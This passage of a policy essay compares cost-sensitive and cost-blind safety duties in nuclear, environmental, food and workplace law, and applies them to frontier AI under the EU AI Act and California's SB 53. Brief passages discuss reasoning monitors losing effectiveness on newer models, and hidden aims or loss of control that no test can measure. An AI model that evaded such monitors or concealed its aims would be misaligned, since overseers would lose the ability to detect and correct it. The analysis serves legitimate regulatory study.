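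American reformers have challenged the standard itself. Radiation rules in many countries require doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Regulators commonly combine this with the assumption that harm is proportional to the dose. On that assumption even the smallest dose does some harm, so there is always something left to reduce. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and that assumption, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own directives.

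ALARA has always taken cost into account. British environmental law requires the regulator to consider economic and social factors, and the Canadian nuclear regulator says that efforts to reduce doses must be worthwhile. If the standard kept tightening anyway, as its critics complain, then a right to object on grounds of cost does not stop the tightening when regulators rarely consider the objection.

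The case for relief is stronger for tiny radiation doses than for extinction. If an engineer estimates a dose at 0.1 microsieverts and the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the true dose is 10 microsieverts, which is still very small. If a developer estimates the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million and is wrong by the same factor, the true risk is 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

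### When the industry sets its own standard

Advances in the state of the art tighten the duty only if whoever defines the term is willing to be strict. In a draft request to European standards bodies in December 2022, the Commission defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this almost circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards have to match the state of the art or whether the state of the art is whatever the standards contain. They think that for medical devices the phrase means something close to current good practice in the industry, which may be less than technology allows.

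That reading is riskier for frontier AI than for reactors. A nuclear regulator can compare a new design with plants that different companies have built in several countries. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they hold much of the knowledge about which safeguards work. The promises in their own safety policies could become the test of whether they have complied with the law, and if they all left out a useful safeguard, none of them would fall below the standard.

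There is also no settled body of practice to borrow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. Most existing standards for managing AI risks concern narrower systems, and some emerging safety practices depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A regulator that took common practice as its standard would excuse these organisations from a task that safety engineers in other fields regard as basic.

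British regulators have a partial answer, because they decide for themselves what they will recognise as good practice, subject to the courts. An approved code carries the most weight and unwritten industry custom the least. When industry guidance differs from ONR's view, ONR's own guidance should record the difference if possible. This approach works only if the regulator knows enough to disagree with the industry, and it gives individual officials a lot of power. Reactor designers complained to Radov and colleagues that a supposedly flexible system had become prescriptive, with rules that depended on each inspector's experience and opinions.

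### Reasons to hold a safeguard back

A developer adds to its own duty when it shows that a new safeguard works. Suppose its researchers find a way to detect people trying to evade a filter, and the method would cost $300 million a year to run. If they complete a convincing trial, the company and its rivals must pay for the safeguard. If they leave the trial unfinished, the method remains experimental and nobody has to use it.

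Whether the company gains by waiting depends partly on its rivals. If the same safeguard would cost each of them $500 million a year, the company would have a $200 million annual advantage over each, and it might ask the regulator to make the safeguard compulsory. A company whose rivals could run the safeguard for less would have the opposite incentive.

A duty that weighs cost reduces the developer's temptation to keep quiet about a new safeguard. If the new method prevents harm worth $20 million a year, then with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer need not spend more than $200 million on it. Because the method costs $300 million, the developer can publish the trial and still decline to use it. Under a duty that ignores cost, it would have to spend the $300 million once it published. If a safeguard's benefit is much larger than its cost, both duties would require it, so the developer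 has the same reason to keep quiet under either.

This prediction is based on incentives, and developers also have reasons to publish, such as their reputation and their researchers' careers. Still, consultants advised some medical device makers to keep cost analyses in separate documents, so it would be unwise to assume that every developer will volunteer a result that costs it money. An inspector could ask to see unfinished safety research as well as the safeguards in use.

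### How the standard can fall

Competition can lower common practice. Suppose five leading developers each test a model for six months before releasing it, and then three of them cut the period to two months to keep up with one another. If the state of the art means technical capability, the standard remains six months, because developers can still do everything they could do before. If it means what companies usually do, the standard has dropped to two months, and the other two developers may shorten their testing as well.

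A standard can also stay the same when it should rise. Radov and colleagues, who do not claim to be experts on the Fukushima accident, understood it to reflect inadequate standards from the 1970s that later managers and regulators may have left unquestioned out of inertia. Reforms have often come after disasters. The NRC lists twelve major changes to American regulation that followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Developers and regulators could learn in the same way from smaller AI accidents, but they could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

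An AI safeguard may even stop working without anyone changing it, because the models themselves change. A HEPA filter, by Devanney's description, captures 99.97 percent of particles of a certain size, and those particles do not become harder to capture. One AI safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, for signs that it intends harm. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

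Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of a model's harmful plans this year, but only 50 percent of those of next year's model. If both models make the same number of harmful plans, five times as many will escape notice next year, even though the developer has done the same work. Inspectors who only check that the monitor is running would pass the developer both times. To detect the decline, they would have to test the monitor again on each new model, and a developer whose monitor had weakened would need other safeguards to make up the difference.

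### Hazards with only experimental remedies

Even a strict regulator can require only what the definition covers. Under the Commission's draft, the state of the art does "not necessarily" include experimental research, so an assessor has some room to ask for new methods, but a developer has a good argument for refusing.

For an established technology, it is sensible to leave out experimental methods. A hospital would not want a device maker to fit an untested part merely because it was new. Regulators can also manage when no method exists, as the boiling water reactor shows. Its charcoal beds were to cut discharges of radioactive krypton and xenon by 99.997 percent, but the Environment Agency knew of no practicable way to capture carbon-14, so the plant would release it from the stack. The agency could accept this because operators can measure carbon-14, which allowed it to set an annual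 limit. Regulators cannot set a similar limit on how close a model comes to escaping human control, because nobody can measure that.

The duty would therefore be weakest against the hazards people understand least. A developer with well-established security could truthfully say it had met the state of the art, even if it had done nothing about hidden aims in its models.

ALARP might demand more here than AFAP as device assessors apply it. ONR treats good practice as only a starting point when a hazard is novel. It expects the business to start with the safest option and to consider partial measures if that option is not practicable. Suppose an experimental test has a one in five chance of working, and would remove an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 if it did. The expected reduction in risk is 1 in 50,000, which is worth $1.6 trillion at the usual value of a life. A developer that honestly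 weighed cost against this benefit would have to try the test at almost any price, but a developer required only to adopt established measures could ignore it.

The one-in-five figure is a guess. An unreliable test can also do harm if staff relax other controls when a model passes. A regulator that required experimental safeguards would have to require them in addition to the established ones, and give the developer no credit for passing a test until there was good evidence that the test worked.

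## Laws that excluded cost: bans, non-enforcement and successes

A duty to reduce risk regardless of cost, taken literally, requires regulators to forbid most risky activities. Critics of such duties therefore predict that regulators will either impose bans or, if they are unwilling to do that, stop enforcing the law. Legislatures have excluded cost from several safety laws since the 1950s, and some of those laws fit the prediction much better than others.

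### Medical devices after 2012

The bar on economic considerations for medical devices came in annexes to the 2012 edition of the risk-management standard, whose main text did not change. The annexes listed seven points, including this bar, on which a manufacturer could follow the standard and still fall short of European law. Another was that manufacturers had to apply every control option that would improve safety, even if the first had already made the risk acceptable.

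Organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices in Europe. A working group of notified bodies and device industry representatives set out its response in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). The group asked where risk reduction was supposed to stop and warned that a strict reading might keep safe and affordable devices from patients.

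Its solution was to restore the points at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. The manufacturer could treat a risk as acceptable if death or serious harm was unlikely. Otherwise it had to reduce the risk, but could stop once it had applied the controls in a recognised technical standard. If no standard existed, it could write its own criteria from past data, medical practice and the state of the art. It had to record those criteria, and certifiers would check the record.

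The group was not neutral, since twelve of its eighteen members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the Commission had not accepted the paper. But the group had a respectable legal argument. Under the preamble to the 1993 device directive, duties to reduce risk were to be interpreted in light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection", but the annexes excluded economic considerations.

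Some consultants gave the advice about separate documents that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise, but the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, did not. It accepted that manufacturers should ignore economic considerations in risk management, and suggested that they could remove the ALARP region from their assessments.

Europe did not ban medical devices, and it kept the wording that requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible. BSI, a certification body, was still telling manufacturers in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) that all the European rules required this. In practice, certifiers accept state-of-the-art measures, which are much less than the wording demands but more than nothing.

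### Seven air pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the American Clean Air Act of 1970 fits the prediction that a law excluding cost will go unenforced much better. It required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants, meaning those likely to cause deaths or serious irreversible illness, and to limit their emissions to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". It did not mention cost. After listing a pollutant, EPA had 180 days to propose limits and another 180 to make them final. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, though EPA could give them up to two years.

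Many of these pollutants cause cancer, and EPA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was completely safe. On that assumption, only zero emissions would provide a margin of safety. EPA concluded in 1979 that a zero limit would end steelmaking, oil refining, coal and nuclear power, and the mining of almost any mineral.

EPA never imposed such a limit and seldom imposed any other. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and regulated seven, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Its rules for those seven covered only some of the sources.

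Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* covers the record up to the mid-1980s. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford, EPA regulated asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride, but it finished the first three only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a court order. Under President Carter, it listed three more pollutants but completed no limits. Anne Gorsuch, who ran EPA for the first two years of the Reagan administration, listed and proposed nothing. Meanwhile, EPA was studying 37 pollutants it considered priorities, and estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

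When EPA did regulate a carcinogen, it considered cost. It thought about banning asbestos emissions but instead limited visible emissions and set rules for certain operations, partly because of the economic consequences of a ban. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, it required the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. EPA had estimated that plants without controls caused from less than one to twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near them. Although the statute did not mention ALARP, EPA used roughly the same test to justify not requiring zero emissions, saying that closing the industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk.

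Graham blames the small number of rules on the statute's design, especially its ban on weighing costs and benefits. Listing a pollutant committed EPA to very strict limits on a very short timetable, so officials who feared the consequences studied the science longer and put off the listing. Wichers and colleagues report that an EPA official similarly told Congress that doubts about whether the agency could consider economic effects had made it reluctant to regulate some pollutants.

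Wichers and colleagues also blame poor data, slow procedures and the near certainty that industry would challenge any strict limit in court. Politics clearly mattered too, since EPA's output under the same section varied from one administration to the next. And EPA did consider cost when it regulated vinyl chloride, but this did not lead to many other rules. Excluding cost probably caused much of the damage, but it did so together with a listing step that let EPA avoid the duty by doing nothing.

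### Separating the safe level from the margin

The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the vinyl chloride limits, and EPA settled in 1977 by proposing stricter ones with zero emissions as the eventual goal. EPA took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985, citing unreasonable costs and the lack of any better control technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council then asked a federal appeals court to rule that section 112 required zero emissions whenever EPA could not identify a harmless level.

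All eleven judges rejected that argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). Judge Robert Bork wrote that Congress would not have closed whole industries without a single member mentioning it, and that "safe" does not mean free of risk. The judges also rejected EPA's approach. EPA's lawyer had told them that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, EPA could set the limit at 99, provided 99 was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. The judges thought this based the limit on technology instead of health.

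They divided the decision into two steps. EPA first had to decide what level of emissions was safe, based only on the risk to health, and could not consider cost or feasibility at this step "under any circumstances". If it found no acceptable level, it had to set the limit at zero. Once it had found a safe level, it could set the limit lower to provide the ample margin, and could then consider cost and feasibility. The British system has a similar division between the tolerability limit and ALARP.

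The court did not say how much risk was safe. EPA answered that question two years later for benzene, which causes leukaemia. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), EPA said it would normally accept a cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for a person who breathed the most polluted air near a plant for 70 years. It called this a benchmark rather than a rigid line, and said it would also consider how many people were exposed and how good the evidence was. To provide the margin of safety, it aimed to reduce the lifetime risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

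EPA then applied the approach to several kinds of plant. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, existing controls had already cut benzene emissions by at least 98 percent, and EPA expected the remaining emissions to cause about one cancer every 300 years nationwide. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year, or $60 million for each cancer prevented even if they had removed all the remaining risk. EPA expected them to achieve very little and did not require them. It did require better controls on benzene storage tanks, which reduced the highest individual risk from as much as 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that EPA expected its final benzene rules to cut emissions by 20,000 tons within two years.

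Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to require the greatest reduction achievable "taking into consideration the cost", then later to check whether the remaining risk was too high. Wichers and colleagues doubted that the new programme would work better than the old one, but EPA wrote standards for well over a hundred categories of industrial plant, often years late. Environmental groups later argued that the amended section required EPA to reduce the remaining cancer risk to 1 in a million. The D.C. Circuit (2008) denied their petition.

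EPA produced far more rules once it could openly consider cost. But Congress had also stopped it from delaying rules by not listing a pollutant, so this history does not show how much each change contributed. The record of British nuclear regulation suggests that regulators who are allowed to weigh cost do not always do so sensibly.

### Carcinogens in food

An American rule on food additives came closest to a true ban. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that an additive was safe before they used it. Under a clause named after Representative James Delaney, no additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause applied however small the risk or useful the additive. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham call it "a bright line of zero risk" in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*.

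In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to enforce the duty literally by proposing to ban saccharin, a popular sweetener that had caused bladder tumours in rats. Consumers protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and ordered a warning label instead. Researchers later found that saccharin caused the tumours in a way that does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

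The FDA also tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved Orange No. 17, a dye used in cosmetics, after calculating that the lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 19 billion. Later in the year of the vinyl chloride ruling, the same appeals court held that the version of the clause covering colours allowed no such exception, although it had earlier found discretion in the words "ample margin of safety".

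The clause caused the worst problems with pesticides. If processing concentrated a pesticide residue above the level permitted in the raw crop, the residue counted as an additive and the clause applied. EPA might therefore have to refuse a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using a more dangerous one that was already approved. In 1987 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, called this the Delaney paradox. EPA tried to disregard negligible risks, but in 1992 another appeals court ruled that it could not.

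Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, with no votes against. The new test required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which for carcinogens meant a lifetime risk of roughly 1 in a million. With narrow exceptions, EPA still may not consider a pesticide's value to farmers. Congress thus fixed an unworkable zero-risk rule by allowing a very small risk, while still largely excluding cost.

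The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a food dye that had caused tumours in rats. The agency had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because of the cancer evidence, but took 35 years to do the same for food. Food makers can use other dyes, which is a large part of why this ban caused less uproar than the one on saccharin.

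### Air quality standards

The Clean Air Act excluded cost from another decision, with much better results. Section 109 requires EPA to set national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air, such as ozone, lead and fine particles. The limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1980 an appeals court rejected the lead industry's request that EPA consider the industry's costs. The D.C. Circuit noted in the vinyl chloride case that a Senate report had said polluters "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

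The Supreme Court settled the question in *Whitman v American Trucking Associations* (2001). EPA had tightened its limit on ozone in 1997 and set new limits for fine particles. Trucking companies and other businesses sued, and a lower court sent the limits back because EPA had not explained why it stopped where it did. Like the device certifiers who complained about AFAP, the judges could see no principle behind the choice, since any lower limit would have prevented some further harm.

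The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act required EPA to set limits "requisite" to protect health, which the justices read as sufficient but no stricter than necessary. They also held that EPA may not consider cost in setting them. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the Act did not require EPA to eliminate every risk, however small. The word "requisite" is vague, but it allowed EPA to set limits above zero even for pollutants with no known harmless level.

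Once the national limits are set, each state decides how to meet them and may choose the cheapest combination of controls on power stations, factories and traffic. According to the EPA, combined emissions of the six main pollutants fell by more than three-quarters between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew several times larger. The rules for new cars and the removal of lead from petrol caused much of this fall, so it can't all be attributed to section 109.

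The states missed the original 1975 deadline for meeting the limits. Congress extended it to 1982, and to 1987 for some areas, but many cities missed those dates too. Although the law excluded cost, it still influenced when EPA acted. In 2011 President Obama told the agency to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the need to reduce burdens on business while the economy recovered. Some critics say officials had long weighed costs in private when setting the limits. The duty still continued to produce cleaner air for half a century.

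The legal scholar John Dwyer argued in 1990 that mandates like those in the Clean Air Act are "more symbolic than functional", because Congress sets a lofty goal without explaining how anyone could reach it. Giovinazzo describes other critics who call the goals merely aspirational. The criticism is fair for section 112 before 1990 but harder to apply to section 109, where governments kept moving towards the goal even though it was out of reach at each deadline.

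### The 90 percent cut in car emissions

In 1970 Congress also set emission limits for cars itself rather than leaving them to EPA. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress based the limits on what it thought clean air would require, even though manufacturers said they could not meet them. Daniels cites White House polls from the period showing that only the Vietnam War and the economy concerned Americans more than environmental protection.

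The Act allowed a one-year extension if the technology was not available and the manufacturer had tried in good faith. EPA refused one in 1972. An appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could shut down much of the car industry, while a mistaken extension would mean only somewhat dirtier air for a year. EPA then granted the extension, but set interim limits that led manufacturers to fit most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful substances.

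Honda, then a small manufacturer, had meanwhile shown that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter. Its larger competitors could no longer claim that the limits were impossible to meet, though they could still argue that they were not yet able to meet them.

Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977. Manufacturers met the full limit on unburned fuel in 1980 models and, with some waivers, the carbon monoxide limit in 1981 models. Congress relaxed the required cut in nitrogen oxides to about 75 percent, and the original figure became binding only in the 1990s. The industry made most of the cut it had called unachievable, about five or six years late. It would probably have taken much longer under a duty that let each company argue about cost.

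This law set its target without regard to cost but was more lenient about timing. A manufacturer could not argue that clean exhaust was worth less than it cost, but the industry as a whole could persuade Congress to postpone the deadline.

### Whether strict rules lead to few rules

The political scientist John Mendeloff gives the most developed explanation of the failures in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. OSHA's statute requires it to protect workers from toxic substances as far as "feasible", and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that it could not set those limits by cost-benefit analysis. Mendeloff argued that overregulating some substances led OSHA to underregulate others. Because each limit was so strict and expensive, employers fought it and OSHA spent years assembling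 evidence to defend it. OSHA therefore regulated few substances and left hundreds of others at limits that a professional body had recommended in 1968.

Suppose that each of 20 chemicals kills 100 workers a year. In a decade, a regulator could finish four strict rules that each prevent 95 of those deaths, or 16 moderate rules that each prevent 60. The strict rules would save 380 lives a year and the moderate ones 960, so the regulator could prefer the moderate rules without putting a price on a life.

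The argument holds only if moderate rules are much easier to make than strict ones. OSHA tried to make moderate rules in 1989, when it issued new limits for more than 400 substances at once, mostly based on what professional bodies already recommended. An appeals court struck down all of them in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the existing risk was significant and the new limit feasible. A regulator that must prove its case separately for every hazard will be slow whether its limits are strict or moderate.

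The car standards do not fit Mendeloff's pattern because Congress had written the strict limits into the statute. Opponents could not prevent the limits by wearing down the regulator. They had to persuade Congress to change the law, and for the most part they obtained only delays.

His reasoning does extend to extinction, because risks from different sources add up. If a model could cause a catastrophe in five separate ways, each with a chance of 2 in 10,000, a regulator that put all its effort into removing 95 percent of one risk would reduce the total by 1.9 in 10,000. Removing 60 percent of four of the risks would reduce it by 4.8 in 10,000.

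### Rules that stop short of closing an industry

OSHA's duty belongs to a group of American laws that exclude cost-benefit analysis but still take some account of cost, because "feasible" in these laws means economically as well as technically feasible. Posner's *Against Feasibility Analysis* describes the method as regulating a hazard as far as possible without causing widespread economic disruption, which the agency measures by lost profits, bankruptcies or plant closures. This limit keeps the regulation from becoming a ban.

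Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, examined one feasibility analysis by OSHA and another by EPA. They concluded that the method produces both too much regulation and too little, and has no normative justification. Both errors can happen because the duty depends on the industry's profits instead of the danger to the public. For example, a very profitable industry would have to spend $1 billion to prevent a single death if no company would go bankrupt, while a struggling industry might escape a $10 million measure that would prevent 50 deaths, because the expense would close its plants.

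Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, replied that it matters who bears a cost and what they lose. He argued that once people have enough to live on, further consumption does little for their welfare. A regulation that makes cars or plastics slightly more expensive therefore does the public little harm, whereas a wave of plant closures can seriously harm the people who lose their jobs. He argued that regulators should be strict up to the point of widespread closures. He added that many of the practical defects Masur and Posner found would affect cost-benefit analysis too.

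Driesen answers the charge that the method has no justification at all by giving a reason to treat closures differently from other expenses. But his reply does little to help the workers in the struggling industry, who may die because their employer is poor. A feasibility rule also sets no limit on risk, so it protects even an industry that depends entirely on a dangerous activity.

For frontier AI, the rule would be strict while developers could easily raise money, but would weaken if investors withdrew. A developer close to bankruptcy might ask to be excused from a safeguard just when it was most tempted to rush a release. Because there are only a few developers, a regulator would also have to decide whether one closing counted as widespread disruption. Driesen's concern for laid-off workers would matter less here than in steel, because these companies employ relatively few people and most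 of them could find other work.

### Where a few AI developers would fit

All of these laws kept cost out of at least one decision, so excluding cost cannot by itself explain why some worked. The successful laws set targets that allowed some pollution or risk. Car manufacturers had to meet an emissions limit in grams per mile, and states had to meet a limit on the concentration of pollutants in the air. Section 112 became more workable when EPA adopted a risk of 1 in 10,000 as its benchmark, as did the pesticide rule when Congress replaced zero risk with a reasonable certainty of no harm. Device certifiers had no numerical target and decided for themselves how much risk reduction was enough.

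A legislature could set similar targets for some AI safeguards. It could require a filter to catch a given share of dangerous requests in a standard test, or security to withstand a given kind of attack. It could also set a maximum chance of extinction, but an inspector could not measure that chance. EPA's cancer estimates were also rough, but they started from animal experiments and from workers who had fallen ill.

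Section 112 also failed because EPA could avoid the duty by leaving a pollutant off a list. Because there are few frontier developers, a legislature can place the duty directly on every company that trains a model above a certain size, much as Congress placed one on every car manufacturer. The regulator would have far fewer cases to work through than EPA, which faced hundreds of substances and thousands of plants. The advantage of having few developers would disappear if the duty applied only after the regulator had formally declared a model dangerous.

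Having only a few companies in an industry also gives those companies bargaining power. Congress and the courts were unwilling to shut down the large car manufacturers, so they kept granting more time. Leading AI developers could also warn that enforcement would shut them down, especially if much of the economy had come to rely on their models, and some have already dropped voluntary safety promises. The extra years of smog made people ill, but the manufacturers could still comply later. If an AI developer gets an extension for a missing safeguard and releases the model anyway, the model may cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to comply later. An AI law modeled on the car standards would therefore have to postpone the release along with the safeguard.

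The car manufacturers also had a feasible remedy. Engineers knew how a catalytic converter worked, and Honda proved that the limits could be met. AI developers have similarly feasible ways to improve their filters and protection against theft, so a firm deadline could plausibly force them to do so. Nobody has a comparable remedy for hidden aims in a model. On that problem, developers are more like the plants that emitted carcinogens, for which the regulator knew of no harmless level and no way to reach zero emissions except closure.

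A refusal is easier to sustain when the public would lose less from it. The FDA could withdraw a red dye because food makers had other dyes, but it could not withdraw saccharin. Refusing a single new model might be like withdrawing the dye, since people could keep using earlier models. Refusing all new frontier models for years would be closer to a zero limit on benzene, and a regulator with only that threat available would probably delay acting, as EPA did for most of two decades.

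## What AI law and company policies now require

The European Union has come closest to writing one of the two duties into an AI law, but the provision covers systems that sort job applications or score borrowers. For frontier models, European and American law mostly requires a developer to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, explain why, and keep to its decision. The developer can consider cost in making that decision, even if the law gives it no right to use cost as a defense afterwards.

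### Article 9 and the word "reasonably"

Article 9 of the AI Act covers risk management for high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the developer to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Any remaining risk must also be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The first requirement seems to disregard cost. The second no longer contains the word "reasonably", which the Parliament had wanted and which Fraser and Bello y Villarino interpreted as inviting developers to weigh cost.

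Paragraph 3, however, limits the whole article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. If "reasonably" takes account of expense, a developer could argue that a risk it can reduce only at great cost falls outside the article, so the feasibility wording never applies to it. That would protect the developer more than ALARP does, because ALARP makes the business prove that the cost of reducing a risk is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Read literally, the paragraph also excludes risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which may be the worst ones. A court could avoid this result by reading paragraph 3 as making developers responsible for the risks that design can fix and the businesses that use the system responsible for the rest.

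Legal scholars disagree about what duty Article 9 imposes. Some regard it as ALARP in substance. Others think that by dropping "as far as possible" the legislature allowed ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no margin in favour of safety, and they point to the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. Both readings fit "acceptable" and "reasonably" better than they fit "technically feasible", which doesn't refer to cost.

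The duty does not apply yet, so no court will settle the question soon. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, businesses need the time partly because many of the technical standards are unfinished. Those standards will probably determine what "feasible" means. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

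### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which deals with "systemic risk". The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could do serious damage across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It does not specify how much developers must reduce these risks, and even a 1 percent reduction mitigates a risk. These duties began in August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*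 confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone them.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, contains a more definite standard. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance with Article 55, and those that don't must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

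Measure 4.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets a developer continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The measure contains no exception for cost.

The Code's standard resembles the British tolerability limit more than ALARP or AFAP. Developers cannot use cost to justify a risk above the limit. Below it, the Code requires less than ALARP does, because its safeguards are meant to make the risk acceptable, and once they have, a developer needs no special reason to refuse a further improvement. The main pressure to do more comes from the Code's preamble, which says developers will often need at least the state of the art. The Code defines that strictly,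 as a forefront "that goes beyond best practice".

But the developer itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks, which include loss of control and help with biological weapons. The tiers describe what a model can do, and the developer may add estimates of probability. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the method. The measure does not require it to ignore its own costs when it chooses the method.

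The developer's model in the worked example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. If the developer declares that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, it can release the model as it is. If it sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, it cannot release the model even after tightening security, delaying for six months and removing the dangerous capability, because a risk of 6.9 in 10,000 remains. It would comply with Measure 4.2 in both cases.

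The Code makes the lenient choice harder by requiring a safety margin, which must allow for weak tests, people getting around safeguards, and later improvements in the model. If the developer's estimate could be ten times too low, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 or less. Unlike a disproportion factor, the safety margin does not depend on putting a money value on lives.

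Whether the limit has any effect depends on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must send it a report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one. The AI Office can therefore object, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval, unlike the builder of a German reactor, who did have to wait. The AI Office needs staff who understand the models to object well, and the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

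The Code does consider benefits lost to the public and the burden of compliance. It encourages developers to find ways to guard against biological weapons without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. It also encourages cheaper methods that are at least as safe. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports, but they must still keep risk acceptable. The preamble calls for measures "proportionate to the risks", which relates effort to danger without mentioning the developer's budget.

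In a few places, the drafters specified how much effort developers should make. Outside experts, as well as the developer's own staff, must normally test the model, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer cannot use the expense of a month's wait as an excuse, though it can go without outside testers if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

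### Fines as a limit on cost

Even if a legal duty makes no allowance for cost, fines for breaking it may put a price on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fine must be proportionate and take into account the developer's commitments under a code of practice. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, this article did not take effect when the duties did, so the power to fine applies only from 2 August 2026.

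Suppose the developer in the worked example has a turnover of 40 billion dollars, so the largest possible fine is 1.2 billion. Tighter security costs 200 million, so even a company that cared only about money would probably pay for it. The six-month delay costs 10 billion, so the same company would release the model and accept the fine unless its turnover exceeded 333 billion dollars.

Besides fining the developer, the Commission can order it to restrict or recall a model. Losing the European market could easily cost the developer more than 1.2 billion dollars, so for the most expensive safeguards, the power to recall matters much more than the power to fine. But a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

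### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds and applies safeguards.

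The Act sets no maximum level of risk. A developer could promise in its framework to adopt every safeguard its engineers can build, or only the cheap ones, and in either case it would have to keep that promise. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that drops a safeguard to save money takes a legal risk if it announces that the safeguard was technically impossible. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, while the cheapest measure in the worked example costs $200 million.

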